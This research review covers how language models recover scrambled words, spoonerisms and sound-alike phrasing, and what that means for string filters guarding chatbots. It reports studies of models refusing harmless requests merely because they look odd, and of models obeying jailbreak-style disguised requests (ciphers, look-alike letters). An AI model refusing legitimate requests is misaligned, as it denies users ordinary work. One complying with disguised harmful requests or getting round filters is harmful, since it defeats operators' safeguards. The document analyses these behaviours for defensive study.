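This is one reason some people still like writing keyword rules. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) asked 37 non-programmers to build filters for unwanted YouTube comments. Each person first labelled 100 comments, which the researchers used to test how well the filters matched that person's wishes. Participants then spent up to 15 minutes on each of three methods: labelling examples to train a program, writing keyword rules, and describing to a language model what to remove. The language model caught more of the unwanted comments than the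 other methods did, with about the same precision. But participants found rules easiest when they wanted to avoid a specific topic or event, and the researchers concluded that rules gave people more control and made the filter easier to understand.

A drawback of word filters is that users have to keep updating them. *Ignorance is Not Bliss* (2025) interviewed social media users about filtering abuse aimed at disabled people. Most had never used word filters. One who had used them said she was "constantly updating" hers with new variations, and others complained that their filters hid harmless comments and let hateful ones through.

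Much of that work comes from people trying to get around the filter. String matching suits jobs where nobody has a reason to disguise the text, such as finding competitors' names, a use AWS suggests. A shop's chatbot that mentions a rival will normally spell the name correctly, so an exact search will find it.

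## How people and language models read scrambled spellings

People and language models can both read many words whose letters are out of order. Most research on this scrambles letters within a single word, as in "wrod" for "word". A spoonerism swaps sounds between two words, as in "blushing crow" for "crushing blow", and nobody seems to have published a test of how often language models recover the original phrase. The research on scrambled words shows a good deal about how recovery works, and the closest thing to a direct test comes from cryptic crosswords.

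### The "Cambridge" message

According to a popular social media message, research at "Cmabrigde Uinervtisy" found that the order of letters in a word doesn't matter as long as the first and last are in the right place, because "the huamn mnid deos not raed ervey lteter by istlef". Most English speakers can read the message easily, which makes the claim look convincing. People jokingly call the effect "typoglycemia".

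*Typoglycemia under the Hood* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) points out that the message wrongly credits Cambridge. The message's rule is also wrong. In *Sramcbled wrods*, the linguist Karen Stollznow gives a line that is much harder to read: "Salhal I cmorape tehe to a srmmeus day". This is "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?", the first line of Shakespeare's Sonnet 18. It isn't a perfectly fair test, since "Salhal" has one letter too many, but the original message also breaks its own rule by spelling "research" with ten letters ("rscheearch").

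Stollznow explains why the original message is easy to read. Many of its words are short, so their letters can be rearranged in only a few ways. Small grammatical words such as "the" and "is" mostly keep their normal spelling, which keeps the sentence structure clear. Many of the changes only swap two neighbouring letters, and the text is so predictable that readers can guess much of it.

Scrambled text slows people down even when they can read it. *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres: There is a cost* (Rayner and colleagues, 2006) found that people's eyes stop more often on scrambled text, and for longer, according to *Mind Scramble* (Yu, Mao and colleagues, 2024).

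The message is right that the first and last letters are especially important. *Word Form Matters* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) cites eye-tracking studies in which people recognized words fairly reliably as long as those two letters stayed in place. This suggests that spoonerisms are harder to read than spellings that scramble only the middle letters, because spoonerisms usually change how both words begin. For example, "crsuhing bolw" keeps the first and last letters of each word in "crushing blow", while "blushing crow" keeps only the last ones.

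Psychologists sometimes use spoonerisms to test how well people can handle the separate sounds in words, for example when assessing someone for dyslexia. The tester says two words, and the person has to repeat them with the opening sounds swapped. This requires splitting each word, remembering all four parts and putting them together in a new order. Someone who reads "blushing crow" on a forum has to do much the same to recover "crushing blow", but first has to notice that the sounds have been swapped.

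### Why scrambled words are often recoverable

If readers completely ignored the order of a word's inner letters, they couldn't tell "form" from "from". To find out how often such confusions would arise, Sperduti and Moreo took all 1,094,782 different words in the British National Corpus, a large collection of British English, and put the inner letters of each word in alphabetical order. Only 1,372 of the words, about 0.12%, became identical to another word. When they sorted all the letters, including the first and last, the number rose to 13,904, or 1.27%.

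Some of those words are very common, so the researchers also tested whether context would show which word was meant. They hid one of the confusable words in each of about 2.5 million sentences and had BERT, an early language model from Google, pick the candidate that fitted best. BERT chose correctly 96.58% of the time. It did much worse on a few pairs with similar uses, and chose "spectre" over "sceptre" in only 39% of the sentences where "spectre" was right. The rest of each sentence was spelled normally, so context would probably help less in a message with every word scrambled.

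Sperduti and Moreo then trained three small versions of BERT from scratch, one on normal Wikipedia text, one on text with sorted inner letters, and one on text with all the letters in each word sorted. On a set of eight language tests, they averaged 0.712, 0.675 and 0.694 respectively. With four times as much training, the version with sorted inner letters reached 0.709, while the one with fully sorted words stayed at 0.694. The researchers conclude that sorting the inner letters loses little information and that sorting whole words loses more. They didn't give the normal version the extra training, which might have kept it further ahead.

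"Blushing crow" is probably easy to undo once somebody thinks of swapping its sounds. There are only a few possible swaps, and most give nonsense such as "clushing brow" or "blowing crush". Only "crushing blow" is a familiar phrase, and it fits the sentence "Losing the final was a blushing crow."

### How a model puts a word back together

Language models receive tokens instead of letters, so the same word can reach them as many different sequences, a problem human readers don't have. Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026) show in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* that this happens even without spelling mistakes. GPT-4's software splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", but a capital letter, a space or a bracket can change the split. The variants they list use 22 different tokens. A model has to learn from examples that all these sequences stand for the same word, and each misspelling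 adds another sequence.

The model turns each token into a long list of numbers called a vector, then updates these vectors in a series of steps called layers. In each layer, a process called attention adds information from other tokens to each vector, so by the later layers, the vector for the last piece of a broken-up word can contain information about the whole word.

Wang and colleagues tested how closely that vector comes to match the vector for the normal spelling. They took passages from a reading-comprehension dataset and picked words of at least ten letters that the model normally receives as one token. They kept each word's first and last letters and scrambled none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the letters in between. At the half level, for example, "relationship" became "relatinioshp". To separate the effect of the letters from that of context, they also replaced none,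 some or all of the surrounding words with underscores. They tested the resulting 25 combinations on 7,556 samples.

Their measure, SemRecScore, compares two vectors at the same layer:

SemRecScore = (x_o · x_s) / (‖x_o‖ ‖x_s‖)

Here x_o is the vector for the original word and x_s is the vector for the last token of the scrambled one. The score is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and around 0 if they are unrelated.

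The main tests used three Llama models from Meta, with 1 billion, 3 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). At the start, the vectors for scrambled and normal words were unrelated, even when the scrambling was mild, but they grew more similar from layer to layer. By the last layer, their similarity was close to 1 for words with a quarter of their inner letters scrambled and about 0.5 for words with all their inner letters scrambled. In the largest model, the similarity for badly scrambled words fell again in the later layers, and the researchers suggest that the model had started to treat them as unrelated words.

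The score also seems to reflect how much a scrambled spelling affects the model's predictions. The researchers compared pairs of scrambled versions of the same word. When one version was much more scrambled than the other, it nearly always had a lower score and changed the model's predictions about the following text more.

Context made little difference to the models' scores. They hardly changed as underscores replaced more of the sentence, and dropped slightly when no other words were left. This was true even when all the inner letters were out of order. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models rely mainly on a word's letters, whereas people turn to context when the letters aren't enough.

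Their attention measurements fit this. The more scrambled a word was, the more its last token attended to the word's own pieces. Much of this came from particular "attention heads", units within a layer that each compute attention separately. Some of these heads were active in the first layer. The overall pattern was the same when the researchers removed the context.

The choice of words may explain why context had so little effect. Hardly any English word except "relationship" could turn into "relatinioshp", so a human reader wouldn't need the rest of the sentence either. Context would have mattered more with "form" and "from". Llama models also process text from left to right, so the words after a scrambled word couldn't affect the vectors that the researchers measured.

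These results are hard to apply to "blushing crow", because both words are spelled correctly and a model has no scrambled spelling to restore. A model that relies mainly on the letters may take the phrase literally. Only the context suggests a swap, and a model that reads from left to right can't begin to undo it until it reaches "crow".

### Tests from GPT-4 to GPT-5.4

*Unnatural Error Correction* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2023) presents Scrambled Bench, the best-known early test of how language models read scrambled text. It used news from March to August 2023, which the models were unlikely to have memorized. Models had to restore 418 scrambled sentences in one task and answer 346 questions using scrambled text in another. The researchers scrambled all the letters in a word, all but the first, or all but the first and last, and left numerals unchanged.

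Each model's score was the share of the edit distance between the scrambled sentence and the original that it removed. GPT-4 removed over 95% in nearly every setting, even when all the letters in each word were scrambled. For example, it restored "oJn amRh wno het 2023 Meatsrs" to "Jon Rahm won the 2023 Masters". GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and the other models did much worse when the first and last letters of words were scrambled too.

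Answering questions was harder than restoring sentences. The researchers measured how much more accurately a model answered when the text was readable than when it was made of random letters. With every word scrambled, GPT-4 kept 87.8% of that improvement. On a set of maths problems, scrambling the questions lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 66.9% to 64.2% and GPT-3.5's from 52.8% to 29.9%.

A year later, Yu and colleagues tested eight models, ranging from the small Gemma 2 2B to GPT-4o, on more than 20 kinds of scrambling. These are the percentages of school maths problems that four of the models solved:

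| Model | Normal text | Inner letters scrambled | All letters scrambled | Each word reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 59.3 | 29.8 | 6.5 | 1.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77.0 | 64.0 | 32.8 | 5.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97.0 | 88.0 | 51.3 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4o | 91.8 | 89.8 | 82.7 | 68.3 |

Yu and colleagues also asked the models to restore the scrambled problems to normal spelling without solving them. On reversed words, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 68.1% and GPT-4o scored 95.3%. These scores aren't directly comparable with those for solving the problems, because the two tasks are scored differently and failing to read one word can lead to a wrong answer in maths. But the gap is so large that these models were probably better at recovering words when asked to than when they had to do it as a step in another task. A user who types "blushing crow" to get past a filter may well not ask the model to unscramble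 it.

The same study shows why a correct answer doesn't prove that a model recovered the text. On yes/no questions about short passages, GPT-4o scored 91.3% with normal spelling and 92.7% with every word reversed. The model could probably answer some of the questions from general knowledge or from a few recognizable words.

Scrambling also broke words into more tokens, so the text took more computation to process. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, scrambling the inner letters made the yes/no questions 46.5% longer in tokens and increased the time to answer them by 18%. As with people, the beginnings of words mattered more than the ends. Scrambling the first part of each word did more damage than scrambling the last part in 87.5% of comparisons.

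All these models are old now, but newer ones still have trouble with misspellings. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, changed a single character in one word out of ten, by replacing a letter with a neighbouring one on the keyboard or by swapping two adjacent letters. Averaged over four sets of questions, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 90.8% to 81.5% with the keyboard errors and to 85.8% with the swaps. When it reasoned at length before answering, its accuracy fell further, from 90.5% to 75.8% with the keyboard errors and to 81.8% with the swaps.

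This seems odd because GPT-4 succeeded with much worse scrambling. Zhu and colleagues report that damaged numbers caused most of the failures on the maths problems, which may be part of the explanation. A reader can usually repair a misspelled word, but can't tell from the text that "15" has been changed to "16". The tests also used different questions, so they don't show that GPT-5.4 is worse than GPT-4 at recovering words. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), a survey of earlier work, found that misspellings lowered the performance of every language model tested.

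Zhu and colleagues trace the damage to words breaking into unfamiliar tokens, which then attract a lot of attention. Adding fillers such as "um", which lengthen the text without breaking up any words, had little effect on accuracy. When the researchers reduced attention to the broken pieces, accuracy on maths problems fell by as much as 31 percentage points. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that models use those pieces to rebuild the word.

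A model can also mistake a scrambled word for a different one. *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026) tested DeepSeek-OCR, a model that reads text from images. The model correctly read "ayreadl" as "already", but read "eepetadr", a scrambled "repeated", as "expected". Someone who saw only the output would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

Rabe and colleagues give examples of spelling errors by ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini from November 2025. By then, the leading models could correctly count the Rs in "strawberry", which earlier models had famously got wrong. But Gemini miscounted when the researchers added an R to the word and a remark in brackets. Other examples involved made-up and misspelled words. The researchers picked the examples from a few attempts, so they don't show how often the models failed. Stronger models have since come out.

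Counting letters is also a different skill from recovering a word. A model that automatically reads "strawberrry" as "strawberry" has recovered the word, but might miscount the Rs as a result.

Undoing a spoonerism requires rearranging letters as well as recognizing them. Rabe and colleagues trained a small model with extra information about the letters in each token. Its accuracy at counting letters rose from 12.6% to 27.4%, but it never spelled a word backwards correctly. The much larger GPT-4o did well at restoring reversed words, so this may be a limit only of small models.

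### Spoonerisms in cryptic crosswords

A cryptic crossword clue usually contains a definition of the answer and some wordplay that leads to it. Spoonerisms are a traditional kind of wordplay, and clues normally announce them with the name "Spooner". In the invented clue "Serious setback for Spooner's embarrassed bird (8,4)", the embarrassed bird could be a "blushing crow". Swapping the opening consonants gives "crushing blow", which means a serious setback and has words of eight and four letters.

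Language models used to be poor at cryptic crosswords. *Are LLMs Good Cryptic Crossword Solvers?* (2024) describes the accuracy of earlier systems as modest. *What Makes Cryptic Crosswords Challenging for LLMs?* (2024) asked models to sort clues into five types of wordplay, not including spoonerisms. When given only the names of the types, Llama 3 chose the same one for every clue.

Models have become much better since then. In *Darmok*, Chatterjee (2026) gave several models the seven puzzles from that year's *Times* Crossword Championship in London, three times each. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved all 630 clues, taking a median of about four and a half minutes per puzzle. Claude Fable 5 solved the puzzle perfectly in 19 of its 21 attempts and scored zero on the other two because a safety filter blocked them.

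Chatterjee lists spoonerisms among the standard kinds of wordplay but doesn't separate them from other clues in the headline results. GPT-6 Astra solved every clue in those puzzles, including any spoonerisms, so the best models can probably undo a sound swap when told there is one.

But a crossword gives a solver much more help than a forum post does. The word "Spooner" signals the swap, the definition gives the meaning, the numbers in brackets give the length of each word, and crossing answers supply some of the letters. In Chatterjee's separate test of three models on individual clues, the models solved between 44% and 64% of clues when more than 100 words fitted the known letters, and between 85% and 97% when 100 or fewer did. A solver can also sometimes guess the answer from the definition and work out the wordplay afterwards.

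A direct test would put spoonerisms into ordinary sentences and ask about something else, to see whether the model noticed them. It could then repeat the questions with a hint that some sounds had moved. The test should include swaps that produce real words and swaps that don't, like "bleavy how", which also depend on knowing how words sound. It should include some normal sentences about crows, to check whether the model finds spoonerisms that aren't there. It should also avoid famous examples such as "blushing crow", which has been in dictionaries for so long that a model could know what it stands for without undoing the swap.

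## What text-trained language models know about sound

A reader can undo "blushing crow" just by moving letters. Many other sound swaps also change the spelling, so a language model has to know how words sound to undo them, even though it may have learned only from text.

### When moving letters isn't enough

One of the best-known lines attributed to Spooner is a toast to "our queer old dean", meaning "our dear old queen" ("queer" here means odd). The onsets of "dear" and "queen" are swapped. Swapping the letters "qu" and "d" back gives "deer old quean", which sounds right but still doesn't match a filter for "dear old queen".

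The swap is much tidier in the notation of the CMU Pronouncing Dictionary, which lists American pronunciations. These are its entries without the stress marks:

| Intended word | Sounds | Swapped word | Sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| dear | D IH R | queer | K W IH R |
| queen | K W IY N | dean | D IY N |

Only the "D" and "K W" sounds change places, but in ordinary spelling "ear" also becomes "eer", and "een" becomes "ean". A rule that treats "ear" and "eer" as the same sound would work for "dear" but not for "bear", so a model has to know how particular words sound.

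### Learning pronunciation from text

A model that has never heard speech can still learn a lot about it, because text contains many clues to how words sound. Dictionaries and encyclopedias print phonetic transcriptions, which use a separate symbol for each sound. Poems and song lyrics put rhyming words at the ends of lines, so knowing which words rhyme helps a model predict the next one. Misspellings can also show which words sound alike, as when someone writes "deer diary" instead of "dear diary".

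This is the likely explanation, but the studies below tested what models know about sound without tracing it to particular texts.

### Inside a small Llama model

McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025), in *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, looked for information about sound inside Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta. They began with its embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. They trained a linear probe, a simple formula applied to each vector, to predict which of 44 English phonemes (distinct speech sounds) a word contains. The probe got the phonemes right for about 96% of single-token words, compared with 42% with random vectors in place of the embeddings.

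This is weaker evidence than it seems, because English spelling indicates many sounds. If an embedding recorded only that "leet" contains the letter "t", that would help the probe predict a "t" sound. Undoing a sound swap also requires knowing the order of the sounds, but the probe ignores order, so "tap" and "pat" have the same correct answer.

The researchers then tested whether the model uses this information. The probe provides a vector for each phoneme, so they could subtract one vowel from a word's embedding and add another:

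new embedding = E + c(μ − ξ)

E is the original embedding, ξ is the vector for the old vowel, μ is the vector for the new vowel, and c sets the strength of the change. In one test, the model was asked for words that rhyme with "leet" while its "ee" sound was replaced with the "e" of "bed". As c increased, the model's suggestions switched from words with the first vowel to words with the second. For some other words, suggestions with a third vowel appeared in between.

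To find out which parts of the model matter most for rhyming, the researchers compared runs on pairs of words, such as "clean" and "track", for which the model's top rhymes were "keen" and "back". They copied the activity of one component at a time from one run into the other and measured how far the answer shifted, on a scale where 1 is a complete change. One attention head in layer 12 had an average effect of 0.48. The next-highest effect was 0.19, and the average was 0.002.

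When the model is about to produce a rhyme, this head attends to the word being rhymed and makes similar-sounding tokens more likely. McLaughlin and colleagues call it a "phoneme mover head". Some of the tokens it promotes are in other scripts, such as an Arabic "sh" for "plush". Two heads in layer 14 attend to the same word, and the model rhymed normally as long as any one of the three was left on. With all three off, the model built its answers from pieces, such as "l" and then "ush", and only some of the answers rhymed.

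The researchers also checked 100 runs by hand. They called the head's output coherent if five of the ten tokens it promoted most had sounds similar to the target rhyme. A run passed if the model's ten likeliest next tokens included a correct rhyme. These are the results, which add up to only 98% in the paper:

| | Coherent output | Incoherent output |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 55% | 0% |
| Failed | 25% | 18% |

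The model passed only when the head's output was coherent, and even then it often failed. So it could have roughly the right sounds available and still not find a rhyme.

### How tokens hide sounds

A better test of whether a model knows sounds, not just letters, uses rhymes with different spellings. In *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models*, Liao and Shi (2026) collected 200 rhyming pairs that don't end in the same three letters, such as "night" and "kite", and 200 pairs that don't rhyme. They trained probes to tell the two groups apart using vectors from six models, all small or old. At each model's best layer, accuracy ranged from 66% for GPT-2 to 81% for Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Guessing would give 50%, so the models have some information about sound beyond what spelling alone provides, but it is patchy.

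Two other probes predicted a word's syllable count and its pronunciation. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. The best model, Llama 3.1 8B, reached 0.71 for syllables and 0.39 for pronunciation. The pronunciation score is hard to interpret because the researchers numbered the phonemes and had the probe predict the numbers, as if sounds with neighbouring numbers were alike. They chose such a simple method partly to keep the probe from learning pronunciation by itself.

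Liao and Shi blame much of the patchiness on tokens. If "crow" is a single token, the model doesn't receive "cr" and "ow" separately. To test this, they put slashes between letters, so that "boy" became "b/o/y" and reached the model one letter at a time. The best rhyme accuracy rose from 66% to 79% for GPT-2 and from 80% to 85% for Llama 3.1. But slashes didn't reliably help when the researchers asked models directly whether two words rhymed.

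Tokens can also divide words in the wrong places. Llama 3 receives "musical" as "mus" and "ical", but the syllables are "mu", "si" and "cal". Liao and Shi measure this mismatch with a score called STAD:

STAD = gaps where the token and syllable boundaries disagree / all gaps between letters

"Musical" has six gaps between its letters. The syllable breaks fall at the second and fourth gaps and the token break falls at the third, so they disagree at three of the six gaps and the score is 0.5.

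For most of the models, the probes did better on words with a score of 0 than on words with a score above 0.25. With Llama 3.1, the best syllable-counting result was 0.94 for the first group and 0.79 for the second. Some of this difference may arise because a word has as many tokens as syllables when the boundaries match exactly, so a probe could get the right answer by counting tokens. Counting tokens wouldn't help with pronunciation, where the best results were much closer, at 0.39 and 0.35.

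A tokenizer that follows syllables might help, but replacing a finished model's tokenizer is hard. Liao and Shi instead trained Llama 3.1 further on 3,000 general conversations and 1,200 exercises in rhyming, counting syllables and pronunciation. The model learned to write out a phonetic transcription before answering. To decide whether "cat" and "hat" rhyme, for example, it writes /kæt/ and /hæt/ and then compares the endings. It improved on all three skills, but its accuracy fell from 69.9% to 68.8% on school maths problems and from 65.3% to 64.4% on a general knowledge test.

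Even a syllable-based tokenizer would not fully solve the problem with sound swaps. "Crow" has one syllable, and the swap splits it between the onset and the rime.

### Asking models to rhyme and count syllables

Probes can find information that a model doesn't use, so researchers also test models by asking them questions. An early example is PhonologyBench, by Suvarna, Khandelwal and Peng (2024), in *PhonologyBench*, which tested six models. For each word in the rhyming task, the model had to give five rhymes. These are the best models' scores and the human ones:

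| Task | Best model | Score | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhymes for common words | GPT-4 | 69.1% | 86.4% |
| Rhymes for rare words | GPT-4 | 46.1% | 60.4% |
| Syllables in a sentence | Claude 3 Sonnet | 55.3% | 90.0% |

The paper's summary gives the gap in syllable counting as 45%, but its figures show a gap of about 35 percentage points. The human scores for rhymes come from only two people, and those for syllables from one.

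PhonologyBench also tested phonetic transcription. GPT-4 correctly transcribed 58.0% of the common words that OpenAI's tokenizer keeps whole and 49.2% of those it splits. That fits Liao and Shi's explanation. But Claude 3 Sonnet had a bigger gap, 64.8% against 47.3%, although it doesn't use OpenAI's tokenizer. So some of the difference probably has another cause, such as the split words being longer.

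The wording of a prompt can greatly affect a model's scores on these tasks. In *P-CoT*, Jang, Ahn and Shin (2025) gave the same tasks to 12 models, but before each question they added a dialogue in which a teacher explains the task and guides a student through one, three or five examples. With the best version of this prompt, GPT-4o's score for common rhymes rose from 73.0% to 86.0%, almost the human score, and Mistral 7B's rose from 26.8% to 78.8%. Giving GPT-4o the same examples without the dialogue raised its score to only 74.7%. A handful of examples couldn't have taught the models to pronounce hundreds of other words, so they must already have learned more about pronunciation than their original scores reflected.

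The prompt didn't always help. GPT-3.5's syllable-counting score rose from 16.0% to 48.8%, but GPT-4o's rose only from 20.8% to 22.2%. Qwen2.5 7B got slightly worse at phonetic transcription with all three versions of the prompt.

### Knowing a sound and using it

Chinese characters don't reliably show their pronunciation, so a model can't rely on spelling as much as it can in English. *Phun-Bench* (Yue, Shen and Lu, 2026) first tested whether models could write single characters in pinyin, the standard spelling of Chinese sounds in Roman letters. GPT-4o got 99% of moderately common characters right, while three students who were native speakers averaged 72%.

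The students did much better than GPT-4o on tasks that required using the sounds. In one test, the researchers replaced every character in four-character idioms with a different one that sounds the same, which turned the idioms into nonsense. The students recovered nearly all of the originals, while GPT-4o recovered 61.8%.

Yue and colleagues then split the task into two steps. GPT-4o converted 99.6% of the nonsense phrases to pinyin correctly, and it recovered 94.6% of the idioms when given the pinyin. Doing one step after the other should therefore work about 94% of the time. GPT-4o had most of the knowledge it needed but often failed to combine it in a single step. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, recovered 97.7% of the idioms. In the researchers' examples of its reasoning, it wrote out the pinyin first.

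Another test is closer to the task of decoding "blushing crow". It used sentences containing a pun, in which one phrase replaces another that sounds the same. GPT-4o found the pun 97.6% of the time but recovered the intended phrase only 71.2% of the time. A model might similarly notice that "blushing crow" is odd without working out what it stands for. The researchers also told the models that each sentence contained a pun, a hint that a model reading "blushing crow" would not have.

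In a third test, models had to choose which of four words sounded most like a given word. The largest Qwen3 model, using written reasoning, got 99% right when the correct choice differed only in tone, the pitch pattern that distinguishes many Chinese words. It got only 45% right when the correct choice differed in an opening consonant, compared with 25% for guessing. "Dean" and "queen" are similar in this second way, so the result is discouraging for sound swaps.

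A newer model did better on a simpler task. In *Phonological Knowledge of Chinese Characters in Language Models*, Ji, Hu and Hu (2026) had DeepSeek-V4-Flash pick which of two characters sounded exactly like a third. Without written reasoning, it scored above 90% whenever the wrong choice differed in its consonant or vowel part, but only 72.7% when just the tone differed. If models tend to overlook tone, that would help explain the results of both studies, because words that differ only in tone would seem very similar and be hard to tell apart.

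Ji and colleagues also found that in a smaller model, Qwen2.5 7B, a probe could easily identify a character's tone from its embedding. But changing the tone information inside the model affected its answers much less than changing the consonant or vowel information. English doesn't use tone this way, so this weakness shouldn't affect "blushing crow", but it is another reason not to assume that a model can use all the sound information a probe finds.

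### Which sound swaps should be easiest

Swaps that only move letters, such as "blushing crow" and "runny babbit", should be the easiest for a model, because it can undo them using either the spelling or the sound. Famous swaps that a model may remember, such as "queer old dean", should be easy too, even when the swap changes the spelling.

A less familiar example is "two slices of bright wed". Moving the letters back gives "wight bred", which the model has to recognize as sounding like "white bread". Both words are common and have only one usual pronunciation, so a good model should manage it, especially if it writes out the sounds first. "Bleavy how", for "heavy blow", should be harder because neither word's spelling reliably shows the intended sound. Swaps involving rare words should also be harder, since models are worse at rhyming and pronouncing them.

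This ranking is an inference, because none of these studies tested sound swaps. There is direct evidence that models have learned the pronunciations of many common words, and that reasoning in writing helps them use what they have learned. It is less certain that they would apply it unprompted to a phrase like "bright wed" in the middle of an ordinary message. Most of the models tested are small or out of date, and GPT-6 Astra's crossword results suggest that the best current models would do better.

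Written reasoning may make the biggest difference. It lets a model write down "bright wed", swap the opening sounds, try different spellings of the result and check which one fits after "two slices of". A model that answers immediately has to do all of this without writing anything down, much as GPT-4o did when it failed to recover more than a third of the Chinese idioms.

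## What happens when a string filter guards a language model

If a forum's word filter misses "blushing crow", other people see the phrase and may work out what it means. A chatbot behind such a filter may also work it out, and then act on it. It might answer a question its operator wanted it to avoid or, if it can use other software, send a message or change a file. The chatbot can also decline, but a forum's readers have no such protection, because they have already read an insult by the time they work it out.

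### Miss, recovery and compliance

A respelled request to a chatbot causes harm only if the filter misses it, the model recovers its meaning, and the model complies. The probability of all this happening is:

P(harm) = P(miss) × P(recovery | miss) × P(compliance | miss and recovery)

The upright bar means "given that", so the middle term is the chance that the model recovers a request that the filter has missed.

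Suppose an operator has banned the subject of crushing blows, and users send the chatbot 1,000 requests about "blushing crows". The numbers here are invented. The filter misses 95% of the requests, the model recovers the meaning of 90% of those, and it complies with 5% of the ones it recovers:

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.05 ≈ 0.043

The filter lets through 950 requests. The model recovers the phrase in 855 of them and answers about 43. On a forum whose readers recovered the phrase equally often, all 855 would count as failures.

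In this example, the filter does very little about respelled requests. Without it, the model would understand 900 requests and answer 45, only two more than with the filter. The filter is still useful against people who use the normal spelling, but protection against respelled requests comes almost entirely from the model's refusals.

Different defences change different parts of the calculation. This table changes one thing at a time, again with invented numbers:

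| Change | Effect on the rates | Requests answered, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 43 |
| Better matching | Miss rate falls from 95% to 40% | 18 |
| A model that is worse at reading respellings | Recovery rate falls from 90% to 30% | 14 |
| A filter on answers | Adds a fourth factor, a 30% chance of missing a bad answer | 13 |
| Better refusal training | Compliance rate falls from 5% to 1% | 9 |

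A moderation model that checks requests would also lower the miss rate. The recovery rate will probably keep rising, because newer models tend to read better and few operators would choose one that reads badly. That makes the other rates more important.

The rates also affect each other. A heavily altered spelling is more likely to get past the filter, but the model is less likely to understand it. A model might refuse 99% of banned requests in normal spelling and fewer when the spelling is odd. So an operator can't multiply rates from different studies, and the rates must all be measured on the same respelled requests.

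The 4.3% in the first example is the risk from a single request. If somebody tried 20 times, and each attempt had the same independent chance of success, the probability of at least one success would be 1 − (1 − 0.043)²⁰, or about 58%. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that recognizes a request once will often recognize it again, but the accumulated risk is still a good reason to watch for repeated attempts as well as check each message. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra to adjust its behaviour for users flagged as potentially high risk.

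### Why refusal might lag behind reading

The compliance rate is the hardest of the three to predict. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives an influential reason to expect a higher rate for unusual text. A model learns to read from a wide variety of writing, but developers teach it to refuse using a much smaller and narrower set of examples, so it may understand forms of text that its refusal training never covered. The paper calls this "mismatched generalization".

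According to this argument, making models bigger doesn't solve the problem and can make it worse, because a bigger model can read more kinds of text. Wei and colleagues found one kind of disguised text that GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't follow but GPT-4 could, and GPT-4's safeguards were weaker than usual when it read that text.

Simple respellings had much less effect, even in 2023. On 32 harmful requests, GPT-4 complied with 3% in normal spelling, and with 9% and 16% under two kinds of respelling. Claude v1.3 complied with none in normal spelling, and with none and 6% under the same respellings. Refusal training may still cover simple respellings because they are so close to normal text. "Blushing crow" is made of ordinary words, so if a model recovers the meaning at all, its refusal training may well apply.

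*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) treats this argument as an open hypothesis and reports evidence for it. *aiXamine* (2026), a broad safety evaluation, found that even leading models behaved inconsistently across categories of risk. The gap between categories was 47 percentage points in its tests of resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model do what its safeguards should prevent. The paper compares this to overfitting, in which a model does well on examples like those in its training and poorly on others.

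### The reply: a model can refuse what it recovers

A model that can decode a disguised request has the information it needs to refuse it. The disguise may even be an extra reason for suspicion, since people rarely disguise harmless requests. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) gives an example involving o1, one of the company's first models to reason in writing before answering. A user sent a request in a simple letter code, with instructions meant to make the model answer it. In its reasoning, o1 decoded the message, identified the attempt to trick it, and compared the request with OpenAI's policy before refusing.

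OpenAI trained o1 to do this in several stages:

1. It trained a model to be helpful, without any safety examples.
2. It showed this model requests along with the relevant safety policies, and collected answers whose reasoning referred to those policies.
3. It removed the policies from the requests and trained the model on the results, so that it learned to recall the policies by itself.
4. It used another model, which could see the policies, to score further answers, and rewarded the good ones.

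Older methods typically give a model examples of good and bad answers and leave it to infer the rule. A model that knows the rule and has time to reason can apply it to a request unlike any of its training examples. OpenAI reports that o1 was better than GPT-4o both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones that looked harmful, and that the training generalized well to unfamiliar situations. The coded message is only one chosen example, so it shows that a model can decode a request and then refuse it, but not how often that happens.

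*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, an OpenAI paper from August 2025, explains that o3 had refusal training, whereas OpenAI trained GPT-5 Thinking to focus on whether its answer would be safe. A model trained this way can respond to a disguised request without causing harm if it leaves out anything dangerous. "Compliance" in the formula then has to mean giving a harmful answer, not just any answer.

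### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Studies from 2025 and 2026 found models making both kinds of mistake. In *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) asked five models from 2024 to turn text in various ciphers back into English. Claude 3.5 Sonnet exactly restored 99% of harmless texts in one cipher and 95% in another, but only 64% and 61% of harmful instructions. It probably refused many of the others, even though it was asked only to restore the instructions, not follow them. GPT-4o's rate dropped less in one of these ciphers and not at all in the other. The researchers conclude that models able to read such text either respond unsafely or refuse too much.

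Refusing too much can make a model seem safer than it is. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out that tests of disguised requests usually include only harmful ones, so a model that refuses everything in an odd format would get a perfect score whether or not it understood the requests.

Zhang and colleagues gave four small open models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless requests on similar themes. They presented each request normally, and again in look-alike letters with a note explaining that the text was encoded. These are the percentages each model refused:

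| Model | Harmful, normal | Harmless, normal | Harmful, look-alike | Harmless, look-alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92 | 10 | 99 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92 | 11 | 91 | 30 |
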